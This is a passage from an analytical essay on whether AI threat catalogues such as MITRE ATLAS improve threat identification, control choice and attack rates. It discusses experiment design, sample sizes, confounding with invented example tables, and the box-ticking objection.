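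Recent research on ATLAS mostly examines its contents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) compared it with other frameworks and rated it the most comprehensive catalogue of threats to models and their supply chain. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* looked for threats missing from ATLAS. These studies are useful because a catalogue can't help a team notice a threat it omits. But a team can still miss a threat that ATLAS lists if they don't read that far or don't see how it applies to their chatbot.

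### Whether teams choose better controls

The air-traffic experiment is also the best evidence here that catalogues lead to better controls, since experts with a catalogue scored 3.75 for controls, against 2.8 for those without one. The graders considered more than whether a control was in the catalogue. One marked a participant's controls "bad" because the participant had accepted high-impact risks such as radar jamming, while another rated the same work "fair".

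However, the participants didn't have to work within a budget. They could propose every control that seemed relevant, whereas the clinic has to decide whether to use its ten days on guardrails or permissions. A catalogue might help people write a better list of controls without helping them choose from it, especially if, like ATLAS, it leaves out cost and effectiveness.

Organisations that publish mappings between attacks and controls often claim that they improve spending. In January, MITRE (2026) and its partners released a mapping between ATT&CK and a set of cloud security controls, and said that it supports "targeted investments and data-driven decisions". Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Fortinet, sell security products. The mapping would save a team some work, but showing that it improves investments would require comparing the choices of teams with and without it.

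A trial of ATLAS could do this by adding the group that the air-traffic experiment lacked:

| | With ATLAS | Without ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Security specialists | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Machine-learning engineers | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The researchers would randomly assign people to groups that use ATLAS or groups that don't, and give everyone the same system diagram, method and budget, such as 20 days of staff time. Graders who didn't know which groups had used ATLAS would then score the threats each group identified separately from the controls it chose.

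A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many people each group needs:

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ* / *d*)²

Here *σ* is how much grades vary within a group (the standard deviation), and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the air-traffic experiment, grades varied by about 0.6 within a group. To detect half a grade,

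*n* ≈ 2 × 7.84 × (0.6 / 0.5)² ≈ 23

The trial would need about 23 people in each of its four groups, or 92 altogether. At two days each, that is 184 days of skilled work, which helps explain why such trials are rare. MITRE or one of the banks that contribute to ATLAS could probably afford it.

In Labunets's pilot study, some professionals reused controls from earlier jobs, and some groups dropped the method they were supposed to be testing because they thought only the final controls mattered. In later experiments, participants had to explain how the method had led them to their controls. Participants in a trial of ATLAS should have to do the same, because a specialist who proposes limiting a chatbot's permissions may have known to do that long before using ATLAS.

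### Whether fewer attacks succeed

A matrix can reduce attacks only if it changes which controls a team puts in place and those controls work. Even strong evidence that a control prevents attacks wouldn't show that a matrix led anyone to choose it. Coverage figures, such as those from the Center for Internet Security, don't show whether matrices reduce attacks, because they count techniques rather than attacks.

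Before-and-after comparisons are the simplest kind of outcome evidence. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite one for Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for writing safer software. After Microsoft introduced it, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91% from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005.

The practices probably contributed to the drops, particularly the larger one. But each comparison involves two different products, and the count depends on how many people were looking for flaws in each. Microsoft was also assessing its own process, which is much broader than a matrix.

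Another approach is to compare organisations that have a control with those that don't, using incident reports or insurance claims. This comparison is prone to confounding, because the two groups differ in other ways. Well-run companies adopt more controls, and they also train their staff, install updates promptly and keep backups.

In this invented example, the control has no effect. Each year, 5% of well-run companies and 15% of badly run ones have an incident, whether or not they use the control.

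| | With the control | Incidents | Without the control | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies | 300 | 15 | 100 | 5 |
| Badly run companies | 100 | 15 | 500 | 75 |
| All companies | 400 | 30 (7.5%) | 600 | 80 (13.3%) |

Companies with the control average 44% fewer incidents because three-quarters of them are well run. An insurer that looked only at the bottom row might offer a discount for a control that does not reduce incidents.

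Confounding can also hide a real benefit. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning, found that the number of defences an organisation had depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought it was to be targeted. If the organisations that expect attacks are right, those with the most defences will also face the most attacks.

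In the next example, the control halves the incident rate for everyone, from 20% to 10% for frequent targets and from 4% to 2% for the rest.

| | With the control | Incidents | Without the control | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent targets | 300 | 30 | 100 | 20 |
| Other companies | 100 | 2 | 500 | 20 |
| All companies | 400 | 32 (8.0%) | 600 | 40 (6.7%) |

The control now appears to make things worse. In both examples, a researcher can get the right answer by comparing companies that are equally well run or equally heavily targeted, but only with data on those traits. An insurer may know a company's size and industry, but it is less likely to know whether the staff install updates on time.

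Incident records and insurance claims are also imperfect evidence. A company that starts logging its chatbot's tool calls will discover incidents it would previously have missed, so its recorded incident rate may rise even as its security improves. Insurance claims leave out losses too small to claim for, and insurers often learn about a company's controls from a form the company filled in.

A better study would use a change that the companies didn't choose. For instance, an insurer might start requiring a control from all customers whose policies renew after 1 July. It could then compare customers who renewed in June with those who renewed in July. The two groups should be similar in most other respects. Even then, there may be too few recorded attacks on systems like the clinic's to give a clear answer.

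### A shared vocabulary

A matrix might also help by giving people the same words for the same attacks. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, argues that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise", and that ATLAS can help. It bases this on its experience with clients and gives no figures.

Microsoft's interviews show that risks can go unaddressed when one group assumes another has dealt with them. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch was secure against attacks on models. One organisation that rented its models expected the supplier to make them robust. Another interviewee called ordinary software attacks a "known unknown" and attacks on their models "unknown unknown". With a list of named attacks, a team that rents its models could at least ask its supplier about specific ones.

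Training also seems to affect what people worry about. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those who had studied security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning. They found no such link for having studied machine learning. Twelve people are far too few to settle the question, but if the pattern is real, the engineers who build a model may most need a prompt to consider attacks on it.

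The air-traffic researchers heard similar views in focus groups with 20 experts, who had an average of seven years' experience in risk assessment. The experts regarded well-defined terms as the most important factor in sharing results. One complained of situations where people "don't understand each other". In the later experiment, participants saw common terminology as essential in a catalogue, whichever catalogue they had used.

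People can share a vocabulary and still use it differently. Virkud and colleagues found that security products gave different ATT&CK labels to the same behaviour. A survey from FAU, a German university, investigates how much of this inconsistency comes from subjective judgement when professionals classify attacks. For the clinic, the name "AI Agent Tool Invocation" is useful if it helps the booking manager and the chatbot's developer discuss the same risk. It matters less whether they would both choose that label for an incident report.

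### The box-ticking objection

Critics worry that a list of attacks encourages teams to try to cover every item on it. Google's *Beyond checking boxes*, a white paper that promotes its own security services, warns of "The Illusion of 100% Coverage" and contrasts checking boxes with assessing risk. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MITRE ATT&CK for Cloud* advises teams to stop aiming for full coverage, score each detection rule by their confidence in it, and focus on the techniques attackers use against systems like theirs.

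Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, uses four standard questions from threat modelling to explain the limits of a list of techniques. The questions are what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond and whether its work was thorough enough. Cheah uses ATLAS to answer the second question and argues that "taxonomy alone is insufficient". A team that ticks off every technique may have answered that question thoroughly and still have a poor diagram of its system or an untested control.

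Thoughtworks and these critics all dislike box-ticking, but Thoughtworks thinks a matrix can help prevent it. Both could be right about different teams. A developer who has never heard of indirect prompt injection will probably do better with a list, but a manager who gets a bonus for marking techniques as covered may buy a product that covers many of them badly.

Several experts in the air-traffic focus groups preferred to brainstorm first and then open the catalogue to check that they hadn't forgotten anything. This should make teams less likely to use the list as a substitute for thinking about the system. The experiment didn't compare this order with opening the catalogue first, so the advice rests on the experts' experience.

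A company with several product teams could test whether ATLAS helps, using about two hours of each team's time. Each team would spend an hour listing threats from its own system diagram. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would then spend a second hour with ATLAS, while the others spent it looking at their diagrams again. Someone who didn't know which teams had used ATLAS would count how many of the new threats were realistic and how many led to a change in controls. The test needs the teams without ATLAS because people usually think of something new when they look at a problem for a second hour.
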